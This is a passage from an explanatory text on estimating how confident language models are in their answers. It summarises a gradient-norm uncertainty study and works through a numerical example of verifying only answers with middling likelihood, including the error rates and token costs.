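An extra pass can also be used to measure how sensitive a model's answer is to small changes in its parameters, instead of to ask a True/False query. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) do this in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* by running the model forward and then backward. Combining this sensitivity measure with one based on token probabilities gave a mean AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA but a result close to chance on TriviaQA.

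### Verifying only doubtful answers

A system could verify only answers with a middling likelihood, showing those with a high likelihood and withholding those with a low one. Wang and colleagues suggest adaptive confidence estimation as future work, but none of the studies above tests this arrangement.

Suppose a system has 1,000 answers. It shows the 500 with a high likelihood, of which 25 are wrong, and withholds the 200 with a low likelihood. It verifies the remaining 300, of which 180 are right and 120 are wrong. If verification accepts 80% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones, the system shows another 144 right and 30 wrong answers, for a total of 674 with an error rate of 8.2%. Verification adds an average of 48 tokens per question, compared with 159 if the system verified every answer.

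To find out whether those 300 passes were worthwhile, we would compare the number of errors with the number we'd get by showing the 174 middle-group answers with the highest likelihood instead. If likelihood were no help within that group, about 70 of those 174 answers would be wrong, so verification would prevent 40 errors. If likelihood still ranked the group well, verification might prevent none. An AUROC for all the questions doesn't show how well likelihood ranks the middle group, because it includes the easy cases at both ends.

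This arrangement may suit questions with several valid answers. In the headache example, acetaminophen could have a likelihood of about 0.3 because ibuprofen is also right. That might put it in the middle group, where a second query could confirm it. But a misconception that the model states with high likelihood would skip the check.
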